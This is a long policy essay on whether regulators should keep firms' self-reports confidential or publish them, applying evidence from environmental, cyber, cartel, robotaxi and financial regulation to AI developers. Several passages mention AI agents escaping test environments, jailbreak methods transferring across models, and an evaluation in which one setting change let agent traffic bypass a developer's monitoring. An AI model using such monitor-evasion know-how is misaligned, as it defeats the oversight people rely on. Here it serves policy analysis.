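An authority that treats confessing firms leniently needs to know whether they behave better afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such leniency since 1995 under its Audit Policy. If a facility promptly reports a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another, the EPA reduces or waives the fine. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

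In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with similar facilities that had not, in a sample of 19,986. They matched facilities by industry and by the number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

After confessing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an earlier sample average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often. But the improvement was clear only among facilities with no recent violations on record, where releases fell by 23%. For facilities with a worse record, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily have been due to chance.

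In the published article, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that firms that reported their own violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that the lighter scrutiny they received was justified. This is encouraging, but the facilities supplied their own data on chemical releases. Self-reporting may also have been a sign of improvement rather than its cause, for example if a new manager decided both to confess and to repair the tanks. Even then, self-reports could help an AI authority decide whom to inspect. The 2008 results suggest that it should trust them less as a sign of improvement when the developer has a poor record.

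The study is better evidence about leniency than about secrecy. Toffel and Short obtained data on the confessions through freedom of information requests, so the firms evidently confessed without a guarantee that their names would stay secret. Lower fines were enough to persuade them, perhaps because few people would read about the violations.

Many of the violations were also minor. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that had used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it and had been caught breaking environmental law. Companies were more likely to disclose violations of reporting rules than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. An AI authority that offered lower fines without confidentiality might similarly receive many reports of late documents but few of serious failures, such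 as escaped AI agents.

This study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to confess, although the reporting condition predicts that they should. Other research that Toffel and Short cite found more confessions among facilities that had recently faced closer scrutiny, so how strongly firms respond to the risk of being caught is uncertain.

Reporting its own violation can also make a firm look suspicious to the authority. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that he would be more suspicious of a firm that reported itself, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others, though another inspector said she would be less suspicious. A developer that expects suspicion may stay silent even if the authority promises a small fine and complete secrecy.

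### Cyberattacks that companies withheld

Concealment is difficult to study because researchers cannot count incidents that stay hidden. Amir, Levi and Livne, three accounting researchers, partly avoided this problem by studying cyberattacks that companies had kept from investors but that outsiders later discovered. They describe the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). The attacks took place between 2010 and 2015, and the researchers counted an attack as withheld only if the company had clearly known about it before the outsiders did.

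| How investors learned of the attack | Average fall in share value over three days | Average fall over a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it immediately | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| The company withheld it and outsiders discovered it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Amir and his colleagues conclude that companies were hiding the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but the withheld attacks were more severe by two other measures: an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach, and the companies' own estimates of the damage.

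The researchers also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. Investors' suspicion differs from the chance of detection in the reporting condition, but the reasoning is similar, since companies gain less from staying silent once people suspect the truth. Attacks were more likely to be discovered at companies followed by more financial analysts, and those companies were also less likely to withhold them.

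These companies had a duty to tell the public about any attack that materially damaged their business. Many argued that an attack was too minor to report, but the researchers think they usually kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. If so, a confidential report wouldn't help unless it was also kept from claimants.

The evidence on motives is indirect, however, and mixed. Disclosure was more common in high-tech industries, where the researchers assumed the risk of litigation was greater. They reason that this risk makes withholding information more costly. The threat of a lawsuit can evidently encourage either disclosure or silence, depending on whether the company expects to be sued for hiding the attack or for the attack itself.

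The study can't show how many attacks never came to light. The cyberattacks it covers also differ from the 2026 break-ins in one respect, because a company that suffers a cyberattack is at least partly a victim. A developer whose agent attacks somebody else is responsible for the attacker, so it probably has more to lose by disclosing the attack. Supporters of confidentiality can point out that a duty of public disclosure failed to bring out the worst cases. Amir and his colleagues instead suggested that regulators consider tightening the duty.

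In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. The question was about lawsuits rather than news coverage, so the result points more clearly to fear of liability than to fear of publicity. However, physicians may not do what they say they would.

### Cartels and claims for damages

Competition authorities have long relied on confessions, because companies that fix prices do so in secret. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape the fine. The European Commission keeps the confession confidential but names the company when it publishes its decision.

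In 2014 the EU adopted a directive that made it easier for a cartel's victims to claim damages. Leniency applications in Europe fell over the following years, and competition lawyers often blame the greater exposure to such claims. The Commission was already naming companies that confessed, so publicity can't easily explain the fall. If the lawyers are right, the risk of being sued deterred companies that had been willing to confess and be named.

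The timing isn't proof, because there may have been fewer cartels to report, or companies may have thought the authorities had become less likely to find them. The directive also tried to protect companies that confessed. Claimants can't obtain the statement a company made to win leniency, and a company with full immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers.

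Leniency works partly because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A developer that skips a safety test has no accomplice to fear, but the possibility that an employee who knows what happened will write to the AI Office may similarly push it to confess.

### Cruise's account of its robotaxi crash

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, had to explain a failure to regulators while the press was already covering it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

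Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators. They played, or tried to play, a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. It also found that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

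California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. The following year, the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the loss of the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

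Both sides can cite this case. Supporters of confidentiality can say that the press coverage led Cruise's leaders to focus on their public image instead of what the regulators needed to know. Supporters of publicity can reply that Cruise did not explain the dragging even in private meetings.

The reporting condition doesn't explain Cruise's behaviour very well. The crash had witnesses and a victim, and the company's own cameras had recorded the dragging, so regulators were very likely to learn of it. A firm that calculated correctly would have told them everything on the first day. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, among other things. A promise of confidentiality may do little to influence a company that misjudges its position this badly, but the same is true of the threat of a larger penalty.

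Cruise's conduct also had precedents in the car industry. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers responded to unclear NHTSA rules by denying defects and answering information requests with misleading language. One manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled its vehicles because of it. These companies were evading the regulator as well as the public, which suggests they feared the cost of a recall or being held responsible, not only bad publicity.

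### Employees who hold back

A developer can report only what its managers know, and employees may hide failures from them or from outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem while discussing how outsiders could check whether a developer follows its own published safety rules.

Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, believe that speaking up will change nothing, or want to protect their pay. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which groups acted dishonestly when the members shared a reward, and they suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An engineer who owns shares in the developer would lose money if a reviewer's findings delayed the next model, and so would everyone else on her team.

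Legal worries can also keep employees quiet. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not know whether it allows her to answer a reviewer's questions. A written finding that the company knew of a danger and did not respond could later help prove negligence, so the company has a reason to discourage frank answers.

Keeping a review secret from the public removes only some of these pressures. Secrecy protects the value of an employee's shares when a published finding would hurt sales, but a manager can still punish her for what she said in a confidential interview. To protect employees from their employers, Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues add that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that her company released a model before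 finishing a promised test may therefore have no protection if the promise was not legally binding.

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. Most of this evidence comes from accounting and other industries, and nobody has measured how often employees of AI developers withhold information from reviewers.

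### Details that could help attackers

There is also a case for confidentiality when a developer would be happy to publish, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. Bommasani and colleagues note that a method for getting past one language model's safeguards often works on other models too. Publishing the method could therefore endanger customers of companies that had no part in the original failure.

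The same fact gives those companies a strong claim to be told. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning everyone who can fix a specific vulnerability before telling the public. They think developers can publish general information about risks without harming security, especially if the same risks have already appeared in other models. They also argue from experience in computer security that keeping flaws secret will not make AI systems secure, because attackers can find the flaws themselves.

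In ordinary software, a company can usually delay publishing a flaw until it has fixed it. Wei and Heim point out that safety problems in AI may be harder to fix in the model itself. If the developer has no fix, waiting for one could keep the public uninformed indefinitely. An authority would then have to decide whether disclosing the danger would make users safer, even though attackers would learn of it too.

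Confidential reports also create a security risk, because more people hold the information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. An authority that collected descriptions of unrepaired flaws from every major developer would be an attractive target, so it would need good security before it could credibly promise confidentiality.

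These arguments justify withholding technical details, and sometimes delaying an announcement. They don't justify hiding which company failed, or when it told the authority.

### Who else secrecy protects

Supporters of publicity object that confidentiality hides companies' failures from people who have good reason to know about them. Wei and Heim cite research on manufacturers that used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. The victims who settled may have received compensation, but other customers could keep using the product without knowing it was dangerous.

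Secrecy can also hide a regulator's leniency. Toffel and Short had to obtain the EPA's records to judge whether the agency was right to inspect self-reporting firms less often. If the AI Office scrutinized self-reporting developers less, outsiders would want to know whether those developers had improved or had only won the regulator's trust.

Confidentiality might be worth this drawback if it reliably produced reports, but the railway scheme attracted few companies despite promising it. Compulsory reporting can also leave information incomplete, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting systems work better when the people who must report share an interest in solving the problem, or when a safe harbour or other incentive rewards them for reporting.

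All AI developers would benefit from learning how an attacker could steal a model or how an agent could break out of a test. A developer that has broken its own safety promise in order to release a model sooner shares much less of an interest with its competitors, who might welcome the news. Confidential reporting seems more likely to bring out security problems like these than broken promises, unless the authority also has a good chance of discovering the broken promises itself.

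## The case for confidential reports and public outcomes

Under the middle position, an authority keeps a firm's voluntary reports confidential but publishes its own findings, its decisions and the firm's corrections. Suppose the developer in the opening example reports that it released its model nine days before the laboratory finished. The authority keeps that report confidential, but the public later learns that a developer skipped a promised check, what the authority did about it, and whether the developer has changed its release process.

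Whether the public should also learn the developer's name is harder to settle, because most of the reputational loss comes from the name.

### A fine that brings in reports and still deters

In the running example, any fine between 60 and 90 for a confidentially reported violation gets the developer to report and still deters the violation. A fine of 70, for instance, costs the developer less than staying silent, which costs 90, but more than the 60 it gained by skipping the test.

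The reasoning comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, who asked what an authority gains by letting offenders report themselves. In their model, offenders report when

r ≤ ps

where r is the sanction after a report, p is the chance that the authority examines them, and s is the sanction if it catches them. If the authority sets r equal to ps, offenders expect to pay the same whether or not they report, so exactly the same people break the rule as before. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. Suppose it examines each firm with a probability of 30%, and four firms out of ten break the rule and report it. It then examines 1.8 firms on average instead of three, with no loss of deterrence.

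In the running example, the expected penalty ps is 0.3 × 300 = 90, so Kaplow and Shavell would set the fine for confessing at 90 or slightly less, not at 70. An expected penalty of 90 deters a developer that would gain 80 by skipping the test, but if the fine for confessing is 70, that developer can skip the test, confess and come out 10 ahead.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done. Their result also covers accidents, which a firm reports once the harm occurs, but the firm still has to notice the harm. However low the fine for reporting, Anthropic would not have reported its January break-in before August, because it did not know about the break-in until then.

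They also assume that the authority chooses how often it examines people, so it knows p. An AI authority would have to estimate q, which depends largely on journalists, victims and employees. If q is really 0.25, silence costs 75, and only fines between 60 and 75 work. At 0.2, silence costs 60 and the range disappears. Below that, any fine low enough to attract a confession leaves the developer with a profit. Few people outside the developer and the laboratory would know about the late test, so q could easily be that low, and confidentiality couldn't make up for it.

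The figure of 90 also includes a reputational loss, whereas the sanction in Kaplow and Shavell's model is money that the authority collects. An authority can set fines but can't control how customers react. If the developer lost 100 from exposure instead of 200, its loss from staying silent would again be only 60.

### Naming a firm that has confessed

All this assumes the report stays confidential. If the developer expects the authority to publish a decision naming it, it will count the resulting loss when deciding whether to report. With a fine of 70, it can lose at most another 20 from being named before silence becomes the better option. That is a tenth of what it loses from exposure in the example. The authority could cancel the fine and rely on publicity alone, but that works only if the developer loses between 60 and 90 from being named.

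The middle position probably has to treat failures the authority discovers differently from failures developers report themselves. In the first case, the authority should name the developer, since fear of exposure is the main thing that deters firms from staying silent. In the second, it can publish what happened and what changed, but usually not the developer's name. Customers may then never learn which developer broke its promise, which is a loss to them.

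### Concealment penalties

A concealment penalty, C, for firms that knew of a failure and did not report it would raise the cost of silence to q(F + L + C). If the authority publishes every report, reporting costs 220 even with the fine cut to 20. Reporting is then cheaper than silence only if 0.3 × (300 + C) is more than 220, which requires a concealment penalty above about 433, more than four times the ordinary fine of 100.

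| Chance of detection (q) | Penalty needed if reports are public and cost 220 | Penalty needed if reports are confidential and cost 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 1,900 | More than 400 |
| 0.15 | More than 1,167 | More than 167 |
| 0.3 | More than 433 | None |
| 0.6 | More than 67 | None |
| 0.8 | None | None |

The table shows why concealment penalties work better with the middle position than with full publicity. When reports are confidential, a moderate penalty is enough even if the authority discovers few failures, but public reports require a penalty that may exceed what the law allows. For example, if both sanctions counted towards the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover, a concealment penalty of 433 would fit only if the ordinary fine used less than a fifth of the ceiling.

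Such penalties have precedents. Kaplow and Shavell cited American law on hazardous substances, under which a company that failed to report a release could face fines or imprisonment apart from any penalty for the release. Hit-and-run laws similarly punish drivers for failing to report an accident.

The difficulty with a concealment penalty is proving what the firm knew, as the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May illustrate. If it applies as soon as any employee sees a warning sign, it will punish firms that were only slow to understand the sign, but if it applies only when senior managers know, staff have a reason not to tell them.

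A developer can also avoid learning about problems by not testing for them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A penalty for concealment strengthens the incentive not to test, because it falls only on firms that found something. It should therefore be paired with a duty to run certain tests and to keep the records, as in the data-preservation rule that GovAI proposes.

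Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers post a bond before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. This would avoid the trouble Italy had with Clearview AI, because nobody would have to collect money from an unresponsive company. But someone would still have to discover when a developer had withheld information.

### Safe harbours and repeat offenders

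GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which reduce or remove the penalty for firms that report promptly and fully, rather than adopting them outright. That caution seems right, since the evidence from environmental law concerns firms with quite different things to hide.

Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, modelled on provisions in environmental and financial regulation. It would help in the case where the developer stayed silent because victims could obtain its report and win 150 in damages. How much the victims would lose depends on the drafting. They could still sue on evidence they found elsewhere if the rule only stopped them from using the report, but if it cancelled the developer's liability for the failure itself, they would lose their damages so that the authority could get the information.

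*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses "safe harbour" in another sense, to mean a developer's promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test its systems in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators. These protect people who expose failures rather than firms that commit them, so supporters of full publicity would presumably welcome them.

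Safe harbours can reward repeat offenders. In the running example, a fine of 70 prevents this, because a developer that skips a test every quarter and confesses every time loses 10 each time. But the authority may have underestimated the gain from skipping the test, and if it is actually 80, the developer makes a profit of 10 each quarter even after paying the fine.

The authority could exclude firms that have confessed to the same failure before, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does, but those firms would then stop reporting it. An excluded developer would lose 300 from the full fine and full publicity if it confessed again, but still only 90 if it stayed silent. The authority would then no longer hear from a developer with a known problem. Raising the fine with each confession has the same limit, because a developer would also lose less by staying silent once the fine exceeded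 90.

A concealment penalty gives the authority more room to set fines for confessed failures. With a penalty of 200, a firm that stays silent expects to pay 0.3 × 500 = 150, so the authority could charge 70 for a first confession and 130 for a later one, and the firm would still pay less by reporting. The authority could also inspect repeat offenders more often, although a firm that expects confession to lead to more inspections may hesitate to confess even once.

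### Summaries without names

An aggregated summary lets the authority publish what it has learned from many reports without naming the firms that sent them. However, there are so few frontier developers that the names are easy to guess, since even a random guess among five companies would be right one time in five.

In the running example, even a small risk of identification discourages reports. If the fine is 70 and a is the chance that readers work out who confessed, a confidential report costs 70 + 200a, which exceeds the cost of silence once a is above 10%. The authority can compensate by lowering the fine, but it then has to guess how easily readers can use the summary to identify the developer.

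Rivals can make it easier to identify a developer that a summary leaves unnamed. Suppose a summary covering five developers mentions that one developer's agent deleted a customer's records. The other four can truthfully announce that the agent was not theirs, and journalists will then ask the fifth. The four have a good reason to speak up, because customers may suspect all of them if they say nothing.

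Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer a developer's identity from the safety tests a report describes. Their proposal would give trusted government bodies the developers' names and use anonymised versions mainly for other developers and independent experts. But those developers and experts are also the readers most likely to recognise a developer's methods.

The authority could wait until several developers had reported a similar failure, which would delay the summary, or describe the failure in more general terms, which would make the summary less useful. Collecting more reports would help without either drawback. If developers also had to report near misses, as GovAI proposes, a summary could draw on many more events, and a single embarrassing case would stand out less.

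Withholding developers' names from incident reports matters more for some uses than for others. Wei and Heim list discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of such reports. An engineer can learn from an AI agent's escape without knowing whose agent it was. An insurer without the names could perhaps estimate the industry's average risk, but could not charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

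### Publication after a fixed delay

An authority could also keep a report confidential for, say, a year and then publish it with the firm's name. The delay would give the developer time to repair the fault and the authority time to check the facts. Anthropic's account of its first break-ins would have benefited from more time, since the company withdrew parts of it six weeks later.

A delay does much less to protect the developer's reputation. If the developer treats a loss a year from now as worth 10% less than a loss today, a reputational loss of 200 still counts as 180. With a fine of 70, the total loss from reporting is 250, so the developer stays silent. The delay would persuade the developer to report only if customers cared so little by the time of publication that the reputational loss had shrunk below about 20. That may happen with a minor lapse the developer has long since corrected,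 or with a model it has withdrawn, but it is less likely with a serious failure. A developer about to raise money might also value a year's delay, but that is a poor reason for the authority to grant one, because investors are among the people the delay would keep uninformed.

Delay can also harm people who need to protect themselves, so it should not apply to notices to victims, or to public warnings when nobody can identify the victims. The publication date also has to be fixed, because if publication waits until the developer has repaired the fault, the developer can postpone it by working slowly.

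### Independent investigations and published repairs

A public report by independent investigators lets outsiders judge a failure without reading everything the developer told the authority. GovAI would require such investigations in serious cases, including near misses, whereas OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood Research access.

Investigators can also be useful before anything has gone wrong. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which describes this pilot, reports that changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR has since described these flaws publicly. This is close to what the middle position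 recommends, since the developer heard first, repaired the fault and then faced publication. The pilot shows that this arrangement can work with a willing developer, but because Anthropic had invited the evaluator, it doesn't show that a reluctant developer would accept it.

How much a published report reveals depends largely on who controls its text. OpenAI had a broad right to redact the Hugging Face review. In a report on several developers, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell where something is missing. *Embedded Assessments* recommends giving developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the missing parts affect their conclusions. The paper also warns that a developer may press evaluators to leave a near miss out of a short summary because it caused no harm,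 even if it revealed an important weakness.

Developers may agree to more reviews if they can veto publication, but they would use the veto when the findings were bad. Letting developers choose when they are reviewed creates a similar bias, because they may invite evaluators when they expect a good result. A published review that found no problems is therefore weak evidence unless the developer had to accept the review and could not suppress it.

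Publishing a developer's planned repairs and its progress on them can keep pressure on it after the authority has closed the case. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that the developer state which of the evaluators' proposals it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejected the others, and then publish regular progress reports. After the late laboratory test, for example, the developer might promise not to release anything without the laboratory's signature. At the next release, outsiders could ask whether the laboratory had signed.

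Developers can meet such promises on paper without fixing the problem. Homewood and colleagues consider a rule under which a developer found in breach of its safety framework must delay a release until it complies. They warn that a developer eager to proceed may adopt inadequate fixes. Fixes also go out of date as a developer changes its models and tools. Someone independent therefore has to test each fix and retest it later.

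### What four proposals would publish

Four proposals for AI combine these tools in different ways. GovAI's brief covers mandatory incident reporting, and *Embedded Assessments* covers outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Homewood and colleagues discuss voluntary compliance reviews. Kolt and colleagues set out an earlier scheme in which developers report to governments, independent experts and one another.

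| Proposal | What it would publish | What it would withhold | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting reform | Lessons shared across the industry; the recommendations do not specify a public report | Not specified | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators | Detailed reports, outstanding recommendations and the developer's response | Sensitive information, under a narrow right to redact | Findings, until the next report, which is due at least quarterly |
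| Compliance reviews | Anything from the fact that a review took place to a summary of its findings | Detailed results, except from selected customers, industry bodies and governments | Findings, until the review, which is yearly in the fuller versions |
| Responsible reporting | Nothing to the general public | Details of how models are built, from everyone but governments; some developers' names, from rivals and experts | Left open |

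The proposals are less independent than they appear in the table. Several researchers worked on more than one of them, and many were at GovAI. Kolt worked on the 2024 paper while at Google DeepMind, a developer that would have to report under the scheme. The proposals' agreement that some information should stay confidential is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be.

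Kolt and colleagues propose the most protection for developers. A developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own, which gives it a reason to join besides fear of punishment. It could also restrict reports of dangerous capabilities to certain parts of government. But the scheme gives the public no role, so it includes the middle position's confidential reports but not its public outcomes.

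*Embedded Assessments* goes furthest towards publicity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, though neither commitment is a law.

Homewood and colleagues let the developer choose how much to disclose about a review, and describe three levels. At the lowest, the developer announces only that a review took place. At the next, it publishes the overall result and shows a summary privately to important customers, industry bodies and governments. At the highest, it publishes the summary and gives those same groups the details. Technology companies already do something similar with security audits, advertising the certificate but showing the full report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. An announcement that a review took place may reassure customers more than it should, because a developer that failed the review could make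 the same announcement.

These schemes would treat the late laboratory test differently. It harmed nobody and its results were clean, so it would probably fall outside GovAI's incident reports unless an authority counted the untested release as a near miss. Embedded evaluators might come across it, but *Embedded Assessments* recommends a minimum scope that covers the monitoring, security and alignment of AI agents used inside the company, not tests for biological weapons. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, the developer would have to tell governments, other developers and experts that it had not followed its own procedure, but the public would not be told.

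A compliance review is the most likely to find the lapse. The reviewer could turn the promise into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the laboratory had signed off before the release date. But the public would learn the answer only if the developer chose to publish at least a summary of the review and the summary mentioned that check. From 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. If the developer had written its promise into its framework, an auditor could discover the nine-day lapse even if the developer hadn't reported it.

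## Whether to announce an investigation before it is decided

Investigations are slow, so an authority that publishes only outcomes may keep the public waiting for years. If it instead announced each case at the start, some of the firms it named would turn out to have done nothing wrong. Suppose the AI Office announces an investigation into the late laboratory test, and fourteen months later discovers that the laboratory had finished before the release but dated its report nine days late. The developer's customers will have spent those fourteen months believing that it broke a promise it had kept.

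An authority must presume a firm innocent until it has proved a breach. A carefully worded announcement can respect this presumption and still damage the firm, because many readers assume that an authority wouldn't investigate without good reason.

### What early naming could achieve

Naming a firm before an investigation is decided can warn people who are still dealing with it. In 2018 the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened investigations into firms that had advised members of the British Steel pension scheme to move their pensions elsewhere. Almost half of the members who moved had received unsuitable advice. According to the FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024), steelworkers repeatedly asked the regulator whether they could trust their advisers, but it did not name the firms under investigation. A hospital that uses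 an AI scheduling agent would similarly want to know if an authority suspected a fault in the agent.

An authority can sometimes warn the public without announcing an investigation. The FCA placed public restrictions on all the pension advisers before it began investigating them, and the European Commission could similarly order interim measures against a dangerous model.

An announcement can also bring in witnesses while their evidence is still useful. Heese and Leonelli found that employee tips rose after press releases about penalties. Announcing an investigation might work less well, because employees would not yet know whether the authority was willing to punish anyone. The FCA has promised to track why whistleblowers and witnesses come forward under its current policy, which could eventually provide better evidence of whether announcements encourage them.

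Finally, an announcement shows that the authority is doing something and lets outsiders track how long the case takes. If the AI Office announced a case in January and had said nothing more two years later, journalists could ask why.

### The costs of naming a firm too soon

Besides harming innocent firms, early naming can weaken deterrence by making it less rewarding to obey the rules. In the running example, skipping a safety test gains the developer 60 and costs it 90 on average. Suppose the authority also investigates 20% of the developers that ran the test properly, and names them all. If a developer never recovers the 200 it loses from the publicity, obeying the rule costs it 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. Skipping the test then costs only 90 − 40 = 50 more than running it, which is less than the 60 gained, so the developer skips it.

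If the developer recovers half of that loss when its clearance is reported, it loses only 20 by obeying. The difference rises to 70, and the developer runs the test again. An authority that announces investigations therefore needs to publicise the ones it drops just as widely.

An agency that has announced an investigation may be reluctant to drop it. Officials may feel pressure to justify the case, and may stretch weak evidence or leave the case open to avoid admitting a mistake. But the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has backed down at least once. In 2016 it announced investigations into five insurers. It later closed all five investigations without action and gave the closures the same publicity as the openings.

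Firms may also cooperate less if they expect the press to name them after the first formal question. They may answer narrowly and stop volunteering documents. This would hurt an authority that resolves most problems informally. The FCA supervises about 42,000 firms but opens formal investigations into only 10 to 12 of them a year. Early publicity can also prompt a guilty firm to destroy evidence, so even a regulator that favoured openness would have to keep some cases secret.

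### The FCA's 2024 proposal

Under a policy dating from 2001, the FCA announced investigations only in "exceptional circumstances". The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, told MPs that this "basically means hardly ever", according to the UK Parliament's record of the hearing. The FCA usually refused to confirm an investigation even after the firm itself had disclosed it.

In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to decide case by case whether announcing an investigation and naming the firm would serve the public interest. Clyde & Co's *CP24/2 The Financial Conduct Authority’s Proposed Early Publication of Investigations* (2024) lists the benefits the FCA hoped for, including public trust and helping firms understand what conduct it would investigate. In 2022, after the British Steel affair, a parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA consider publishing lists of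 firms under investigation.

The first version of the FCA's proposal gave firms little protection. They would have had one business day's notice, and the FCA had expressly ruled out considering the effect on the firm when deciding whether to announce an investigation, as Hogan Lovells points out.

Most of the financial industry opposed the plan, and the FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) summarises the objections. Firms argued that the public would treat an announcement as evidence of guilt whatever caveats the FCA added. A small company could lose its customers and close before the FCA cleared it. Readers might work out which managers were under suspicion, and worried customers might move their money too soon and pay penalties. Firms also argued that faster investigations would make early announcements unnecessary, because the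 public would soon learn the outcome.

Consumer groups and whistleblowers' advocates supported more openness, but 104 of the 133 replies to the first consultation came from firms, trade bodies and professional advisers, and only 12 from consumer and non-profit organisations. The balance of replies therefore reflects who had an interest in replying more than how the public would weigh the arguments.

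In November 2024 the FCA revised the proposal. It would now consider the harm to the firm and to market confidence, and would normally give the firm ten business days to object and another two before publication. If it still needed to establish the basic facts, it would probably wait at least three months before considering an announcement. It would proactively announce only investigations opened after the policy took effect. Its sample announcements ended with a statement that it had not concluded whether the firm had broken any rules. The FCA usually made one or two proactive announcements about regulated firms a year, and it expected the change to at most double that number.

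The revised paper also explained why leaving out a name can be unfair to other firms. The FCA had investigated the accountancy firm PwC over its audit of London Capital & Finance, an investment company suspected of fraud. Two other firms had also audited the company, so an announcement that named the company but not PwC might have cast suspicion on them. An announcement about an unnamed AI developer would likewise risk casting suspicion on its few competitors.

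### The Lords report and the FCA's retreat

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised the FCA's plan in a report, *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, published on 6 February 2025. UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025) summarises the findings. The committee thought the FCA had not shown why its existing powers were inadequate, and criticised it for refusing to publish a cost-benefit analysis. Witnesses warned that no other country's regulator routinely publicised investigations as the FCA proposed. The committee's chairman, Lord Forsyth, pointed out that less than 18 months earlier the FCA had acknowledged that disclosing an investigation could unfairly damage a firm.

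The committee also objected to how the FCA had consulted. According to Freshfields, the committee asked the FCA in April 2024 to pause while it investigated, but the FCA carried on. The FCA later admitted that the proposal had surprised the industry and that it should have given more warning.

On 11 March 2025 the FCA (2025) told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it would drop the public-interest test for regulated firms, citing a lack of consensus. The final policy took effect on 3 June. It kept the "exceptional circumstances" test and added three situations in which the FCA may say more:

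- It may name a firm it suspects of working without the required authorisation, or of a crime connected with unregulated business, if this would warn consumers or help the investigation.
- It may confirm an investigation that the firm, a related company or a public body has already disclosed.
- It may describe an investigation without identifying the firm, to educate people or encourage compliance.

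In January 2026 it published the first issue of *Enforcement Watch*, a bulletin about its investigations, as Mondaq reported.

The FCA gave up on naming firms early because it could not persuade the industry, not because it found that early naming does more harm than good. It still thought that faster investigations had reduced the risks. The episode is therefore better evidence of how strongly firms resist publicity than of how publicity affects them.

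It also involved an industry where many investigations became public anyway. On 1 June 2025 the FCA had 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms. The public already knew about 22 of them, including 14 that the firms had disclosed themselves, often because they had to inform their investors. A private AI developer may have no such duty, so a policy of confirming only what firms disclose would reveal less about investigations of AI developers.

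### How many investigations end without action

The main objection to naming firms early is stronger if authorities often investigate firms and then take no action. The FCA's figures on how often this happens vary with the period and with what is counted.

| What the figure covers | Closed without further action |
|---|---|
| Past enforcement cases, as the FCA described them in November 2024 | 65% |
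| Investigations, as the FCA described them to the Lords committee | 56% |
| 81 operations closed in 2024/25 | 58% |
| 36 operations closed in 2025/26 | 44% |
| Investigations into regulated firms opened since April 2023, as of June 2025 | None |

The two annual figures come from data reported by Linklaters. They count operations, each of which can include investigations into several firms.

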